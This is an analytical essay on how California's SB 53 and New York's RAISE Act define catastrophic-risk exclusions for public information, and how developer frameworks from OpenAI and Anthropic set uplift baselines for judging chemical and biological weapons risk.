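Neither California's law nor New York's defines "form". As a harmless example, suppose SB 53 treated repairing a tumble dryer as a catastrophe. The owner of a 2003 dryer that no longer heats asks a chatbot for help, and it writes a two-page plan for that model, using the tools the owner has. Every fact in the plan appears on one of 20 public pages, including a scanned manual, a parts list and several forum threads, but no single page contains the plan. Whether the plan counts as already public would depend on what "form" means.

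On a narrow reading, "form" means how a source expresses each fact. The manual gives the fuse's location in a sentence and a diagram, and the plan gives it in a slightly different sentence. The same is true of every other fact, so all the information is public in a substantially similar form, and the exclusion applies.

On a wider reading, "form" includes how the facts are selected, ordered and adapted. The chatbot's user has two pages of instructions on what to do next, drawn from a subject on which the public has 20 pages, most of them about other machines or other faults. The two are not substantially similar in form, so the exclusion does not apply.

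The two readings agree about other outputs:

| What the chatbot writes | "Form" means each fact | "Form" includes assembly |
|---|---|---|
| A reworded copy of one public guide to this dryer | Excluded | Excluded |
| A plan assembled from 20 public pages | Excluded | Not excluded |
| The same plan with an essential step that no page contains | Not excluded | Not excluded |

They disagree only about the assembled plan, but that is the kind of answer for which people use a chatbot. The difference may be large in practice. Suppose the 20 useful pages are scattered among 300 search results, and the owner needs five minutes to judge each one. Finding them takes 25 hours, before the owner has worked out how the pieces fit together. Reading the plan takes ten minutes. (These numbers are invented.)

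A developer could reasonably argue for the narrow reading. Chatbots reword almost everything, so if any selection or tailoring made the exclusion unavailable, the exclusion would cover little more than copied text. The word "substantially" suggests that legislators meant to allow some difference. The exclusion also refers to "information", and putting facts in a new order doesn't obviously create new information.

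The law's definition of the risk as "expert-level assistance" supports the wider reading, because much of what an expert contributes is knowing which published facts matter and how they fit together. If assembling those facts didn't count, a model could guide a beginner as an expert would, and the law would exclude the risk because the facts came from published papers. The phrase "in a substantially similar form" also ought to add something, since legislators could have excluded all publicly accessible information without it. Judge Warren drew a similar distinction when he wrote that not all the data in Morland's article was public "in the same fashion".

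The wider reading seems better because it gives the phrase a purpose and still lets the exclusion cover a reworded Wikipedia article or a summary of one published guide. But it raises a hard question of degree. A plan drawn from two pages on the same site is much closer to its sources than one drawn from 20, and the law doesn't specify how many sources are enough. A sensible test might be whether the people who cause concern could do about as well with the public source as with the chatbot's answer. The question would then be about uplift rather than wording, and a trial can answer it.

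In the meantime, developers have some freedom to choose a reading. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that are reasonable under the circumstances. A company that adopts the narrow reading and leaves assembled plans out of its assessment could probably argue that it acted reasonably. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to several of the law's definitions every year, but "catastrophic risk" isn't one of them. The New York office that will administer the RAISE Act can recommend changes to any part of that law in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

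### What developers compare their models with

Developers' own frameworks mostly base their thresholds on what a person could do with the model, rather than on whether the information is public, so it matters what the model is compared with.

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. ChatGPT had not been released in 2021, so the baseline is roughly a patient person using a search engine of that time. Public facts can still count toward the threshold if the model makes them usable by people who could not have used them in 2021.

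Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers help to more capable people, such as a moderately resourced team with its own experts, with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. "Help" implies a comparison with what the same people could do without the model, and in Anthropic's trials the comparison group usually had only the internet.

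The availability argument is much stronger against the threshold for known weapons than against the one for novel weapons. For known weapons, a sceptic can point to decades of published research and say that the model adds little. Nobody has published a plan for a weapon that doesn't exist yet, so for novel weapons the sceptic has to argue that the expert team would have worked it out without the model. That depends more on the team's ability than on what has been published, which is also why tests on beginners can't settle whether a model has reached CB-2.

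Deciding whether a model crosses a threshold takes evidence, but some companies have acted while the evidence was still uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that AI systems can provide information relevant to biological and chemical weapons, including laboratory instructions. It noted that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The report also found it difficult to tell how far practical barriers still hold people back. It therefore left open how much the models' help changes the outcome, which is a more cautious conclusion than either side's.

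### A baseline that moves

If a developer compares each new model with the last, small changes can add up unnoticed. Using a fixed year, such as 2021, as the baseline is one way to address this.

Suppose a company decides it needs stronger safeguards once a model doubles novices' success rate at some task. With search alone, 2% succeed, and each new model raises the rate by a factor of 1.3 over the one before. If the company compares each model only with its predecessor, every assessment can be accurate and no release will come close to the threshold. Yet after five releases, 7.4% of novices succeed, about 3.7 times (1.3⁵) the rate with search alone. If the company compared each model with search instead, the third would cross the threshold (1.3³, or about 2.2).

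Critics of a frozen baseline reply that it overstates what any one developer adds. Suppose 2% of novices succeed with the tools of 2021, 12% with the chatbots already on the market, and 13% with a new company's model. Measured against 2021, the model adds 11 percentage points, but cancelling its release would lower the success rate by only one point, while the company would lose its product and legitimate users would lose a useful tool. Tools other than AI also improve. If laboratories publish a clearer method in 2024, the benefit would be counted as the model's in a comparison with 2021, even if the model only repeats the method.

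The problem with this reply is that every developer can make it. Suppose three companies each offer a chatbot with which 12% of novices succeed, and people need only one of them. If any one company withdraws its model, users switch to another and the success rate stays the same. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, yet together the three have raised the success rate by ten percentage points. A regulator that accepted the argument from all three would never act, although a rule that applied to all of them could remove most of the increase.

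SB 53 addresses part of this problem by not counting other foundation models as public sources. A developer that relies on the exclusion for public information has to find that information somewhere else, even if rival chatbots provide it. But the law sets no baseline year, so information can still come to count as public because it appears on web pages written with AI.

Other rules mix the two approaches. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework keeps 2021 as the baseline for its threshold, but lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to disclose the change publicly and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. Under the EU code, a signatory can skip independent outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, which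 avoids repeating expensive tests on nearly identical products. But if a developer could keep choosing its latest model as the reference, a series of small differences could again add up to a large one.

The reply about individual responsibility is strongest when a dangerous model's weights are already public, because nobody can recall them and one company's caution changes little. It is weaker when the existing chatbots all run on their developers' own servers, because every developer could still tighten its safeguards. The right baseline therefore depends on the decision. A comparison with the tools of a fixed year is better for judging whether chatbots as a group now need stronger safeguards, and a comparison with current tools is better for judging what one company would achieve by holding back one model. A developer could report both comparisons from a single trial by giving one group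 old-style search, another the chatbots already on the market, and a third the new model.
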